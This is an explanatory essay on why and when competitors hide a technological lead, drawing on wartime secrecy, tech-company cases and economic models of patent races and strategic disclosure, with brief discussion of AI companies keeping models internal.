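# Hiding a technological lead to avoid provoking rivals

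## What does it mean to hide a technological lead, and why would anyone do it?

A competitor that gets ahead in a new technology has to decide how much to let its rivals know. Suppose a battery company has built a laboratory cell that stores twice as much energy as any on sale. Its only serious rival would need a year to do the same at its present pace, and either company would then need another year to build a factory. Announcing the cell now would please investors, bring in early orders from carmakers and make it easier to hire engineers. But the news might also lead the rival to double its research budget and build its own cell in eight months instead of twelve, which is a reason to stay silent.

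The two companies are in a technology race, a competition to reach some technical goal in which much of the reward goes to whoever arrives first. States and laboratories run such races too. The competitor in front is the leader and the one behind is the laggard. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) uses the same terms in its mathematical model of technology competition between great powers. The lead is the time the laggard would need to reach what the leader can do today, so the battery company's lead is one year. Measured this way, a lead depends partly on how hard the laggard works, so news that makes the laggard work harder shortens the lead even if the leader has given away no technical detail.

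Researchers usually can't see how much progress their rivals have made. *Private Information Acquisition and Preemption* (2022) describes firms that fall behind without noticing because a rival's breakthrough happens in private, and firms that keep spending after a rival has quietly given up. Some of this ignorance is unintended, since results take time to write up. Concealment means deliberately keeping progress from a rival through silence, cover stories or understatement.

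### Ways of hiding a lead

Silence is the easiest method and requires no lying. For years Amazon published no sales figures for its cloud business, which rents out computing power. Fortune (2015) reported that the company put that revenue in an "Other" category together with branded credit cards. Executives would mention growth of 40 percent a year, but not the figures behind it. In April 2015, Amazon revealed that the business had taken in $1.57 billion in a single quarter.

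A cover story gives a false explanation for work that outsiders can see. If the battery company starts putting up an enormous building, it can tell the town it is a warehouse. Understatement means admitting to the work but claiming less progress than one has made. During the Second World War, physicists kept playing up the "impossible task" of separating enough uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that an atomic bomb can use, according to Gizmodo, though some of them may have believed it was impossible.

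Understatement can become outright lying. Japan's navy lied about the guns on the *Yamato* and the *Musashi*, the two largest battleships ever built, which it began in 1937 and 1938. The guns had a bore of 46 centimetres, but the navy officially called them 40-centimetre guns. The ships themselves did not stay secret for long. According to NavWeaps, a naval weapons site that draws on standard histories, the American naval attaché in Tokyo reported designs of 45,000 to 55,000 tons in 1936 and could quote the navy minister's secret testimony to parliament.

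By the spring of 1943 Pacific Fleet intelligence had the size of the guns almost right, but in October the Americans intercepted a message about "special type 40 cm" ammunition and leaned back towards the ordinary 16-inch gun. In February 1944 photo interpreters worked out the true size from an aerial picture, but the ship designers who had come to advise them argued that such a ship would be impractical. In June a prisoner revealed that the name was misleading by repeating the Japanese navy's own jokes about it. At the end of August the Office of Naval Intelligence was still discounting the bigger gun. A leader can evidently hide how good something is for years after a rival learns that it is being built, and it helps if the rival's own experts find the truth hard to believe.

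### Motives

The most familiar reason for secrecy is fear of copying, which leads a developer to hide how something is done. A developer may also hide the fact that it is ahead, so that rivals don't increase their effort. People confuse these two reasons, but they call for different behaviour. If the battery company fears only copying, it can boast about its cell as long as it keeps the recipe secret, but if it also fears alarming its rivals, it has reason not to boast. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) allows for the same distinction by treating openness about capabilities separately from openness about source code or scientific results.

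Google's early history shows what a leader may fear, which is that rivals will learn of its success and spend more in response. The company kept its profits hidden until April 2004, when it had to show its accounts to the bankers preparing its sale of shares, according to passages from Steven Levy's *In the Plex* in Startup Book's *Google in the Plex*. But in 2003 the press was already estimating its revenue at $1 billion and its profit at $300 million. According to *Discussion Report* (Vora, 2007), a student's notes on another history of the company, such reports led Microsoft and Yahoo to see Google as a main competitor and begin directing more money in response. This account is second-hand, and it doesn't establish that Google hid its profits to avoid such a response, since a growing private company has many other reasons to keep its accounts private.

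A third motive is to surprise an enemy in a conflict. The owner keeps the weapon secret until it is used. Japan's secrecy about its battleships fits this motive and the fear of alarming rivals about equally well. Japan had 3.5 percent of the world's industrial production in those years and the United States had 32 percent, and leading members of Congress had pledged to outbuild Japan three to one. Japanese designers responded with ships individually better than any American one. Japan had good reason not to alarm the Americans, because the plan would fail if they built the same ship in larger numbers. But secrecy also preserved surprise, since a gun that reaches 45,000 yards, against 42,000 for the American 16-inch, is most useful the first time it is fired at an enemy who doesn't know its range.

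Sometimes a leader also hides its lead from people who are not rivals. In the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025), Daniel Kokotajlo predicts that whoever first builds AGI, meaning an AI as good as the best humans at every cognitive task, will try to keep it secret. He expects the AGI project's leaders to fear public backlash and being shut down, as well as competitors racing harder. He cites the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, as a precedent. Its managers hid it from Congress partly because they thought Congress might cut its funding.

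The last motive is to prevent misuse. A developer may think its invention is too dangerous for others to have. This usually means withholding the invention itself, which the developer can often do without hiding that it exists.

That difference matters for AI, where companies use some models internally before releasing them, or never release them at all. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers, many from leading AI companies, about what would happen to models able to speed up AI research. Half of the 20 who gave a clear answer expected companies to keep such models to themselves. The most common reason, given in 12 interviews, was that releasing a model would help competitors speed up their own work. In ten interviews, researchers mentioned scarce computing power, which a company can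 use either to serve customers or to do its own research. In six, they mentioned the spread of dangerous or valuable capabilities, including the risk that rivals would train their own models on the outputs of a released one.

None of those three reasons is a fear that news of the model would spur a rival on. But the interviewers asked about release, not announcements, and a company short of chips may keep a model internal while telling the public about it. The omission is therefore only weak evidence that companies don't worry about alarming rivals. The answers do suggest that a lot can stay out of sight without anyone trying to hide a lead. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes similar incentives, arguing that automating scarce expertise, including AI development, gives a company an advantage too valuable to pass up, whether or not outsiders ever see the system.

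### Why conduct seldom reveals the motive

Secrecy can keep information from thieves, alarmed rivals, journalists and regulators all at once, so its motive can be hard to identify. Manhattan Project officials had several reasons for it. The Nuclear Museum quotes the secrecy specialist Steven Aftergood on two they gave at the time: less publicity would make it harder for the enemy to learn about the project and would increase the element of surprise. The officials also worried about Congress, so the same secrecy served at least three purposes. Amazon's "Other" category is just as hard to interpret. Amazon may have wanted to keep larger technology companies from noticing how good a business the cloud was, or it may simply have published no more than it had to.

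Outsiders can badly misjudge why a company keeps a secret. Google's AdSense program places advertisements on other people's websites and shares the revenue with the owners. The first idea was to split it evenly. Sergey Brin, a Google founder, thought Google's half was too much because a competitor could offer website owners 80 or 90 percent, so Google gave the owners the larger share. It kept the percentage secret so that no competitor could advertise a better one. According to Startup Book, one of the people running the program spent a year of conference panels hearing that Google must be hiding the figure out of stinginess. When Google published it in 2010, the owners' share was 68 percent, close to what analysts had long assumed. If that account is right, outsiders had roughly guessed the figure but misread Google's reason for hiding it.

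Better evidence comes from documents written at the time, or from cases where the motives would lead to different behaviour, such as a leader that publishes its methods but plays down its results. Such cases are rare, and at AI companies it is especially hard to distinguish the fear of theft from the fear of alarming rivals.

### When hiding to avoid alarm pays

Even a leader who sincerely fears alarm may do better by speaking up. Silence pays only under four conditions:

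1. The rival would respond to the news by speeding up.
2. The leader is able to hide the lead.
3. Silence does not itself give the lead away.
4. The response avoided is worth more than the money, customers, recruits or deterrence that openness would bring.

The questions that follow test these conditions against models of research races and against what states and companies have done.

Some made-up numbers for the battery company show how the conditions work together. Suppose every month in which it alone sells the new cell is worth $30 million. A rival that arrives four months early then costs it $120 million. Suppose also that announcing now would bring in orders and cheaper finance worth $50 million. If the rival is certain to respond and the secret is certain to hold, silence is better by $70 million. But say there is only an even chance that the rival would respond, and a 60 percent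 chance that it won't find out anyway. The expected saving from silence falls to 0.5 × 0.6 × $120 million, or $36 million, and the company should announce. In general, hiding pays when

*r* × *s* × *L* > *B*

where *r* is the chance that the news would make the rival speed up, *s* the chance that the secret holds, *L* the loss if the rival does speed up, and *B* the benefit of openness. This is a little hard on silence, because a secret that leaks late has still saved something. The multiplication is the important part. Two middling doubts are enough to sink a plan that looked good when the leader considered each of them alone.

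Kokotajlo now doubts both *r* and *s* for AI. He used to think that announcing milestones would make rivals race harder, but he now thinks they will race about as hard as they can regardless. He also expects the Chinese government to find out what American companies are doing whether or not the American public does. He points out that Stalin knew more about the Manhattan Project than Congress did. If so, silence would keep the news from voters and customers but not from the rival. These are one forecaster's judgments, and he says he is not confident in them.

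Secrets can also fail without a leak. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, had one rule against publishing vital information and another against publishing anything that might attract attention to the work. The Isegoria blog post *Piecing together of bits of published information is a prime source* reproduces both. Officials asked the press to avoid terms such as "atomic energy", but a list of forbidden words would show anyone who obtained it what to look for, so officials added decoys like "yttrium". How much a rival can learn from silence depends on what it expected to hear. *Chasing Contests* (2024) models a race in which the competitor behind has to disclose a breakthrough at once, so the leader can safely relax for as long as it hears nothing. Without that obligation, the leader can't take silence to mean that its competitor has made no breakthrough. And if the battery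 company has published test results every spring for ten years, its rival will wonder why the first time it doesn't.

Openness often has large benefits. A startup founder told Field and colleagues that AI companies have to raise another $20 billion every year and need growing revenue to show investors, which makes holding a model back expensive. Bostrom notes that researchers prefer employers who let them publish, because publishing builds their reputations. A state's weapon can't deter enemies who have never heard of it. A leader also can't easily bargain with a lead it won't admit to. Stafford and Trager study pacts in which the laggard stays out of one technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return, and it is hard to see how anyone would negotiate such a pact without first establishing who is ahead.

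The rival's response is the least certain part, because an announcement could lead it to either increase or cut its effort. The announcement can show the rival that the goal is achievable. A literature review in *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (2016) describes a model in which one firm's early success always helps its opponent, because it signals that the problem is easier than it looked. The same review lists getting rivals to drop out as one reason firms disclose their progress. Economists call it the discouragement effect when a laggard cuts its effort because it sees little chance of winning. A leader facing such a laggard would lose by keeping quiet.

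## Does a rival who sees a lead speed up or give up?

Economists have mostly studied this question through patent races, in which two firms spend money on research and the first to make a discovery takes the whole reward. In the best-known models, from the 1980s, each firm can see the other's progress. Real firms seldom can, and models in which firms hide their progress give different results. But the older models are the right starting point for a leader deciding whether to announce its lead, because it has to guess what the rival would do after seeing it.

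### Why a laggard may quit

Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues showed in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (1983) that a tiny lead can be enough to make a rival drop out. In their simplest model, two firms do research at a fixed pace, and a firm's chance of making the discovery in any month rises with its experience. The patent would repay the research costs of one firm but not of two. If one firm starts a day before the other, the second should never start.

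The second firm gives up even though, if it stayed in, it would have almost as good a chance of winning as the first. If both firms kept going, each would at some point have enough experience to make continuing worthwhile even against a competitor. The firm that started first would reach that point first. From then on it wouldn't quit, so the other firm would have to, because it would still lose money by continuing. The second firm can foresee this on the first day, so it gives up then instead of spending money on the race.

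The argument fails if the laggard can overtake. It might get lucky at an early stage of the research, or it might speed up before the leader notices. Fudenberg and colleagues model the second possibility. In each period, a firm can take one step, or two steps at more than double the cost, and it sees the other's choice only afterwards. A laggard two or more steps behind quits, and the leader then slows to one step per period. Level firms usually both take two. A laggard one step behind can catch up if the leader takes only one step, so each firm has to make its pace unpredictable.

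Suppose the patent is worth 100, a single step costs 8 and a double step costs 20. The leader has one step left and the laggard has two. If both finish in the same period, the firm that has gone further gets the patent, and a coin toss decides if they have gone equally far. In equilibrium, where neither firm could do better by changing its plan, the leader takes the double step 60 percent of the time and the laggard quits 76 percent of the time. On average, the leader nets 80 and the laggard nets nothing. If both had one step left, each would net 30 on average.

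The sooner rivals can see each other's moves, the less hope the laggard has of catching up. As the delay approaches zero, any lead is enough to make the laggard quit. So to deter the laggard, the leader needs both a visible lead and the ability to see the laggard's moves in time to respond.

Harris and Vickers (1985), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, found that the winner of a race often behaves as if it had no rival. Which competitor wins depends on how far each has to go, how much it values the prize, how patient it is and how efficiently it does research. A competitor that starts further back can therefore drive the other out if it values the prize enough. This means a company that reveals a six-month lead may not discourage a rival that wants the prize much more.

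### Why rivals try hardest when they are level

Real firms can cut research spending without stopping research altogether. In *Dynamic R&D Competition*, Grossman and Shapiro (1985) model a race of two equally difficult steps in which two firms choose how much to spend. In their model, the leader always spends more than the laggard, and if the laggard catches up, both spend more than before.

A firm's effort depends on how much its next success would add to what it can already expect. A leader one step from the patent is already likely to win, so winning adds only part of the patent's value. If the laggard draws level, the leader's prospects worsen and the leader has more to gain by finishing quickly. The laggard also has more to gain once it is level, because its next success would then win the patent rather than only close the gap.

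In the simplest version of this race, firms don't mind waiting and the cost of effort rises with its square, so doubling effort costs four times as much. The table shows how much each firm's equilibrium effort changes, with effort at the start set to 100.

| Steps left | Effort of firm A | Effort of firm B |
|---|---|---|
| A has 2, B has 2 | 100 | 100 |
| A has 1, B has 2 | 105 | 70 |
| A has 1, B has 1 | 186 | 186 |

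Firm B cuts its effort by 30 percent when it sees A complete the first step, which is the discouragement effect. If B then completes the step too, its effort jumps from 70 to 186. Harris and Vickers (1987), in *Racing with Uncertainty*, found the same pattern in a race where only the gap between the competitors matters. In that model, leaders try harder than laggards, and both try harder as the gap narrows. In their second model, which also accounts for how far each competitor has come, they could establish this only under certain conditions.

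Kocourek (2021), in *Revealing Private Information in a Patent Race*, proved a related result for the two-step race when firms do mind waiting. When a rival completes the first step, a firm that hasn't completed it cuts its effort, and a firm that has completed it increases its effort. A leader that announces its progress would therefore slow down a rival that is behind but speed up one that has secretly caught up, and the leader may not know which kind of rival it has.

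Grossman and Shapiro ran simulations with prizes from 20 to 500 and a wide range of costs and interest rates, and the firm that fell behind never increased its effort. However, they constructed an example by hand in which it does. Each firm has only two speeds, and the slow one is free. Both start slowly because neither wants an expensive contest. When one gets ahead, it speeds up for the finish and the other speeds up in response, so a visible lead ends the slow pace that both would have preferred to keep all the way.

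Under other assumptions, a firm that is behind has more reason to compete. In most of these models, a firm that has spent years on a step without completing it is no closer than a firm that has just begun. Doraszelski (2003), in *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation*, assumes instead that past work counts. Under some conditions, the firm that is behind then tries to catch up by working harder than the leader, which can ease off and rely on what it has already learned. Kocourek notes that Johannes Hörner (2004) studied a race with no finish, in which a firm earns money for as long as it is ahead. In that race, firms don't necessarily compete hardest when they are closest. A company that sells a new generation of its product every year is arguably in this kind of race rather than a race for one patent.

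### Learning that the goal can be reached

In the races discussed so far, both firms know how hard the problem is. With a really new technology, they often don't know whether anyone can solve it at all, so a leader's success is also evidence that it can be done. *Dynamic R&D Competition under "Hazard Rate" Uncertainty* (Choi 1991) was the first paper to model such a race. Neither firm in it knows the hazard rate, which is a firm's chance of succeeding in the next short stretch of time. When one firm completes an intermediate stage, the other learns that it is behind, but also that the project may be easier than it feared.

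Either effect can be larger, so the leader's success doesn't always help the laggard, although the literature review mentioned earlier describes Choi's model as if it did. Choi also suggests that the model could help explain why firms sometimes shelve an innovation.

How much a laggard learns from the news depends on how pessimistic it was beforehand, and there is a simple formula for that in *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure*. Suppose both firms begin with a belief *a* that the first stage is solvable. If it is, each firm solves it at an average rate *h*, and whoever solves it announces this at once. After a time *t* without any announcement, the belief has fallen to

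*a*e^(−2*ht*) / (*a*e^(−2*ht*) + 1 − *a*)

Suppose two firms start out thinking there is an even chance that an innovation is possible. If neither has succeeded by the time a single firm would on average have done so (*ht* = 1), they put the chance at only 12 percent, because both firms' failures count as evidence. If one firm then announces a success, its rival's estimate rises to 100 percent. Malueg and Tsutsui (1997), in *Dynamic R&D Competition with Learning*, found that firms unsure how easy an innovation will be reduce their research as time passes without success, and may leave the race. A leader whose rival is becoming discouraged therefore has a good reason not to announce its success.

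### A worked example

The two effects can be compared in a single race with two steps and a prize worth 100. In each period a firm has an even chance of completing a step, and firms that finish the race in the same period share the prize. The leader has completed one step. The rival has completed none and must decide whether to pay a one-off cost to enter.

If the rival thinks the leader hasn't completed a step either, it expects to win half the time, so entering looks worth 50. Its real chance is worse. The leader has an even chance of finishing in the next period, which ends the race. If the leader fails, the rival has an even chance of drawing level, and from there it wins half the time. If both fail, they are back where they started. The rival's chance of winning, *w*, is therefore

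*w* = (½ × ½ × ½) + (½ × ½ × *w*)

which gives *w* = 1/6. Entering is really worth 16.7.

Suppose first that entry costs 20 and everybody knows the goal is reachable. A rival that thinks it is level enters because it expects winnings of 50, but one that sees the lead expects only 16.7 and stays out. The leader then wins for certain instead of five times in six, so showing the lead is worth 16.7 to it.

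Now suppose entry costs 10 and the rival thinks there is only a 15 percent chance that the goal is reachable. If the rival knows nothing of the leader's progress, it values entry at 15 percent of 50, or 7.5, and stays out. If it then sees the leader complete a step, and that step proves the goal is reachable, entry is worth 16.7 and the rival enters. The leader's chance of winning drops from certainty to five in six, so this time showing the lead reduces its expected payoff by 16.7.

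The two cases differ because of what the rival believed before the news. Without the news, the rival values entry at 50 times the probability it assigns to the goal being reachable. With the news, it values entry at 16.7. The two values are equal when that probability is one in three. In this race, news of a lead can therefore keep out only a rival that put the probability higher than that, and bring in only a rival that put it lower. If the cost of entry is above both values or below both, the news makes no difference.

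A bigger lead can also deter the doubtful rival. If the race had three steps and the leader had completed two, a rival starting from nothing would win only one time in eighteen. Entry would be worth 5.6, less than the cost of 10, so the rival would stay out even after learning that the goal was reachable. A leader with a doubtful rival might therefore do best to hide its lead while it is small and announce it once it is large, if it can keep the secret that long.

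### What laggards have actually done

Evidence from real industries fits the models rather poorly. Lerner (1997), in *An Empirical Exploration of a Technology Race*, studied the computer disk drive industry, which seemed especially suitable for detecting races. Firms that trailed the leader innovated more, the opposite of what the models of Grossman and Shapiro and of Harris and Vickers predict.

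Some older models also predict that trailing firms will innovate more than leaders. The economist Jennifer Reinganum argued in the 1980s that a firm already selling the best product gains less from a better one than a challenger does, because much of the new revenue would replace revenue it already has. Disk drives were also a succession of races, so a firm that lost one round could still win the next. Lerner found the pattern weaker where rivalry probably mattered less, as among firms making drives for their own computers or in periods with many entrants. This makes it more likely that the trailing firms were responding to competition, and less likely that they were simply due for a new product. However, Lerner measured how often firms in different positions innovated, not how they reacted to the news that someone was ahead.

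Drug companies may have reacted little to their rivals' research. The industry is a good test because a new drug can look like a winner-take-all prize, which firms should be especially likely to race for. In *Racing to Invest?* (1994), Cockburn and Henderson used internal data on individual research programmes at ten major pharmaceutical firms, which is far more detailed than company accounts. They found that a firm's spending on a programme was only weakly related to its rivals' spending, after allowing for scientific opportunities open to everyone. The firm's own strengths and how quickly it could change direction mattered more. Hiding a lead would have gained such a firm little, since its rivals weren't going to change their plans much either way.

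Laboratory experiments support the models better, though not uniformly. Daniel Zizzo (2002) had volunteers play a version of Harris and Vickers's race and found only limited support for its predictions. Yves Breitmoser, Jonathan Tan and Zizzo (2010), in *Understanding Perpetual R&D Races*, used races without a fixed end. Players invested most when they were close together, and in most versions of the experiment one player tended to gain a lasting lead, much as the discouragement effect predicts. But small rule changes that in theory should have altered the outcome completely had much less effect on how people played. The volunteers also knew the rules, the odds and that the prize existed, so these experiments don't show how people respond to news about whether a technology is feasible.

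The discouragement effect seems less dependable than the simplest models imply. It requires a single prize, a known goal and a rival with no easy way to overtake. Where companies sell one generation of a product after another, a lead won't reliably make rivals give up.

### When the laggard is a state

The firms in these models lose only their research costs if a rival wins. A state may lose much more, for instance if the winner gets a weapon that it can't defend against. Even a state as rational as any firm would take this larger loss into account when deciding whether to speed up or give up.

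In the earlier race, where entry costs 20 and everyone knows the goal is reachable, a firm that sees the lead stays out. A rival state might also suffer a loss *D* if the leader wins. If it stays out, it suffers that loss for certain. Entering gives it a one-in-six chance of winning 100 and avoiding the loss, which is worth (100 + *D*)/6. This is more than the entry cost when *D* is more than 20. So a state that minds losing more than a fifth as much as it would enjoy winning will enter a race that a firm would stay out of.

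If the loss is 200, entering is worth 50, the same as it was to the firm that mistakenly thought it was level. The state would have valued entry at 150 if it had believed itself level, so seeing the lead still lowers its estimate, but not enough to change its decision. And if this fearful state had doubted the technology, giving the goal only a 15 percent chance of being reachable, news of the lead would more than double the value it put on entering, from 22.5 to 50.

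Coming second is also worth more to a state than to a firm. A firm that comes second in a patent race may have nothing to sell, but a state that builds a weapon second still has the weapon, and may be able to deter the first state from using its own. The Soviet Union went on to build an atomic bomb after the United States had already built one. In the models the prize is for being first, but a state in this position mainly wants the weapon itself, so it has no reason to stop when another state gets it first.

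Unlike a firm, a government does not have to show investors a profit. Officials who have been asking for a bigger programme for years can point to the rival's success, and a legislature that refused them before may approve the money. News of a rival's lead can therefore raise spending even if the state's chance of coming first has fallen.

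## When do competitors in a race keep a breakthrough secret?

In most of the races described so far, each firm could see how far the other had come. When progress is private, a firm has to estimate its rival's position, and its estimate changes over time even if it hears nothing. Kocourek worked this out for the two-step race. The longer the race goes on, the more likely it is that the rival has completed the first step. But a rival that completed it long ago would probably have won by now, so the estimate levels off below 100 percent. If firms worked at fixed speeds and were twice as fast on the second step as on the first, it would level off at 50 percent.

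A firm still on the first step gradually works less because it increasingly suspects that it is behind, while a firm that has completed the step gradually works harder because it suspects that the race is close. A leader that stays silent therefore already benefits from some discouragement, as long as its rival really is behind. Whether it should reveal its breakthrough depends on what effect the news would have beyond that.

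### Hiding a breakthrough so that a rival keeps doing research

*Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races* (Kim and Poggi, 2025) models two firms racing to develop a product. Both already have a slow technology for developing it. At every moment, each firm divides its resources between developing the product with that technology and researching a faster one. A firm that sees its rival find the faster technology moves resources out of research and into development.

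An example with made-up numbers shows why. Suppose development takes an average of four years with the slow technology and one year with the fast one, and finding the fast one takes an average of two years. Each of these times is random, with the same chance of success at every moment. While neither firm has the fast technology, research is the better route because research and development together take three years on average, instead of four. Once the leader has it, the rival has a 20 percent chance of winning if it develops the product with the slow technology, but only 17 percent if it keeps researching. If the leader hides its breakthrough and the rival keeps researching, the leader wins 83 percent of the time instead of 80.

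After hearing the news, the rival in this example spends the same amount of money more effectively. So a leader can have a reason to hide its progress even from a rival that is already working as hard as it can, which Kokotajlo's argument about AI companies doesn't allow for.

The leader could instead patent the fast technology and sell its rival a licence. In a February 2025 version of the paper, Kim and Poggi found that firms do this when progress is public and nothing prevents a deal. When progress is private, they keep the technology secret instead of patenting it, even if a patent holder could dictate the terms of the licence. The May version adds that very large rewards for winning and strong prior-use rights both discourage disclosure. Prior-use rights let a firm keep using an invention that it was already using in secret when somebody else patented it.

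The example illustrates both conditions if each firm spends $10 million a year and a patent holder can charge as much as its rival will pay. The table shows the leader's expected profit from its discovery onward, in millions of dollars.

| Prize | Patent and license | Conceal, with a prior-use right | Conceal, without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 78 | 75 | 64 |
| 400 | 318 | 325 | 284 |

A licence saves both firms money by ending the race sooner, and that saving is the same whatever the size of the prize. The advantage of keeping the rival on the wrong route grows with the prize, and with a prior-use right it exceeds the saving once the prize is above $190 million. Without that right, concealment is a bad bet, because the rival has a one-in-three chance of finding the fast technology and patenting it before the leader finishes, and the leader would then have to pay to use its own discovery.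 These figures slightly overstate the value of concealment because they assume an unsuspecting rival. A rival that expected concealment would move some resources into development sooner.

It is unclear how much prior-use rights affect what companies do. In *Prior User Rights*, Lemley (2025) counted only four American court decisions on substantive claims of prior use in thirteen years, and the court found that the statute applied in just one. Few firms seem to need the right in court, although some may keep secrets because they rely on it.

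Firms can also mislead a rival by hiding a failure. Kocourek describes work by Ufuk Akcigit and Qingmin Liu (2015) in which a firm that reaches a dead end keeps quiet so that its rival wastes money on the same project.

### Revealing a breakthrough so that a rival quits

In Kim and Poggi's model, the rival can fall back on a slower technology. A rival whose best alternative is to give up and save its money may react very differently. *Strategic Disclosure of Intermediate Research Results* (Gill, 2008) models a patent contest in which the leader sometimes reveals an interim result even though the rival learns something useful from it. The announcement shows that the leader is committed to the project, which may persuade the rival to quit.

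The leader has to weigh that chance against the knowledge it gives away, because even a small leak can lead the rival to enter. In the earlier race with a prize of 100 and an entry cost of 20, a rival that sees the leader one step ahead expects to win only 16.7 and stays out. Suppose the leader's announcement gives the rival some chance of completing its own first step at once, which would make entry worth 50. The rival has to pay the entry cost before it finds out whether it can use what it has read. A one-in-ten chance raises the expected value of entry to 20, which equals the cost. If the chance is any higher, the rival enters, and the leader has given away part of its lead without deterring anyone.

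In a 2004 version of the paper, Gill found that the leader becomes more secretive as more knowledge leaks. When the two firms' products don't compete strongly, the leader reveals results that are promising enough but may keep very good ones to itself. Gill also found that when development is cheap, the leader can deter its rival just as well by staying silent. The likely reason is that the rival assumes a leader will finish a project that costs little to finish.

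Kocourek leaves out leaks by assuming that a firm can prove its success without showing how it achieved it. Samsung did this with a video of its folding phone, and SpaceX does it whenever it launches a rocket in public. Even without leaks, revealing a breakthrough may spur on a rival that has secretly caught up. The leader also gets no information in return, because once one firm has revealed its breakthrough, the other will always keep its own secret.

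In Kocourek's model, whether firms reveal a breakthrough depends on how hard the research is. If it is very hard, the rival is probably still far from success, so firms reveal a breakthrough at once. If it is easy, the rival will soon catch up, so they never reveal it. At intermediate difficulty, each firm would prefer the other to reveal first, and both may wait. Firms that can choose whether to reveal do better than firms that have to reveal everything or can't reveal anything.

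When competitors doubt that the goal can be reached, the leader has a further reason for secrecy, which grows stronger with time. In *Strategic R and D success announcements* (1995), firms announce a success that comes early enough in the race and suppress one that comes later. Similarly, in the model in *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure*, nobody discloses an interim success after a certain date. By then, the rival may be so discouraged that news of a success would bring it back into the race.

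### Why stronger patents can delay disclosure

A firm may also stay silent because its invention isn't finished. Hopenhayn and Squintani (2011), in *Preemption Games with Private Information*, studied a race in which two firms improve their inventions until one ends the race by taking out a patent. A firm that waits can patent a stronger invention, but it risks the rival patenting first.

If each firm can see the other's progress, this fear escalates. Each firm is willing to patent a bit earlier to beat the other, which gives the other a reason to patent earlier still. Secrecy reduces the fear because neither firm knows whether the other is about to patent. Both wait longer and patent better inventions, though they become more nervous and less choosy as time passes. Hopenhayn and Squintani found that secrecy can even benefit both firms. If the winner's patent doesn't reduce the value of the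 loser's own work, secrecy moves them closer to the timing they would choose as a single team.

Spying can lead to more disclosure, since a firm that can't keep its progress secret has less reason to delay disclosing it. Hopenhayn and Squintani suggest that the growth of industrial espionage may be one reason American firms have patented more since the mid-1980s. They present this as an addition to another explanation, changes in patent law.

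Stronger patents should, on the face of it, encourage firms to disclose. But they also make it more attractive to wait for something better to patent. Suppose a firm has an invention worth $100 million, and a patent would let it keep 40 percent of that. Turning the invention into a product costs $20 million, so patenting now is worth $20 million. Another year of research would cost $14 million and make the invention worth $150 million, but there is one chance in five that the rival patents first and leaves the firm with nothing. Waiting is worth

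0.8 × (60 − 20) − 14 = 18

so the firm patents now. If stronger patents let it keep 80 percent, patenting now is worth $60 million, but waiting is worth

0.8 × (120 − 20) − 14 = 66

and the firm keeps its invention secret for another year.

In Hopenhayn and Squintani's model, stronger patents delay disclosure when research is expensive compared with development. A firm will pay for another year of expensive research only if it expects a large improvement, and the larger the improvement, the more a stronger patent adds to its value. When development is more expensive than research, stronger patents lead firms to disclose sooner. This seems to be the case in seed breeding. Hopenhayn and Squintani (2016), in *Patent Rights and Innovation Disclosure*, fitted a later model to that industry and found that weaker patents would lead firms to patent later. They calculated that this would raise social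 welfare by 46 percent.

Patents also give firms that are behind a reason to publish. A patent office compares each application with what is already public, so a firm that is losing a race can publish its research to make it harder for the leader to get a patent. The law article *Strategic Disclosure* credits this idea to Gideon Parchomovsky. A rival's decision to publish therefore doesn't necessarily mean that it is confident.

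### What a rival can infer from silence

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each argued in 1981 that a seller who can prove the quality of its goods can't gain by keeping quiet. The same reasoning applies to a race in which every firm can prove how far it has come, on a scale from 1 to 10, and wants to look far ahead so that its rival will quit. A firm at 10 reveals its position. The rival then knows that a silent firm is at 9 or below, so a firm at 9 reveals its position too, and then a firm at 8. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only a firm at 1 has no reason to speak, so the rival knows that a silent firm is at 1.

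If rivals respond to a lead by speeding up, firms want to look weak, so the unravelling starts with the firms that have made the least progress. A firm with no progress proves that it has none, then a firm with a little progress proves how little it has, and so on until only the firm furthest ahead is silent. Rivals can then infer its lead from its silence, so secrecy would not prevent their alarm.

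A leader can hide a breakthrough because a firm usually can't prove that it has not made one, as Kocourek also assumes. Showing visitors ten empty laboratories doesn't prove that there is no eleventh. A laggard that can't prove it is behind therefore looks the same as a leader that is hiding its lead. A weak firm that wants to look strong has less cover than a leader that fears alarming its rivals, because strong firms can prove their strength and the weak firm can't.

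Unravelling can also stop partway if a rival doubts whether a firm has anything to reveal, as Ronald Dye showed in 1985. Suppose firms want to show off their prototypes, which would score anywhere from 0 to 100 in a test, with every score equally likely. Half the firms haven't run the test, and a rival can't tell whether a silent firm has a bad score or no score. Firms that score below about 41 then stay silent, and the rival rates every silent firm's prototype at about 41. A firm loses this cover if news gets out that it has run the test, even if nobody leaks the score. A leader that wants to keep a result secret therefore also has to hide that it has one.

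Angenendt, Ganglmair and Oh (2021), in *Strategic Information Disclosure*, give a formula for what a rival should infer from silence. If the rival believes at first that the leader has a breakthrough with probability *θ*, and a leader with a breakthrough announces it with probability *μ*, then after hearing nothing the rival puts the probability at

*θ*(1 − *μ*) / (1 − *θμ*)

Suppose a rival initially thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the leader has made a breakthrough. If the leader announces four out of five breakthroughs, its silence lowers the rival's estimate to 17 percent, but if it never announces any, the estimate stays at 50 percent. A company known for announcing its successes can therefore hide a breakthrough more easily than a company known for secrecy, although it can't do so often without losing that reputation.

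The law can also affect what people infer from a company's silence. Marinovic and Varas (2016), in *No news is good news*, modelled companies that risk a lawsuit if they fail to disclose bad news. The threat also leads them to announce less good news, since people can take silence as a good sign. A rival may likewise infer from the silence that the company is doing well.

### What firms do with pending patents

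Researchers can test some of these ideas with patent applications. In the United States and many other countries, the patent office publishes an application 18 months after filing. Until then the applicant can keep it secret, or announce that it exists without saying what is in it. Bollinger Motors, an electric truck maker in Detroit, filed a provisional application in November 2019 and announced it in a press release seven weeks later. The patent office didn't publish the full application until May 2021.

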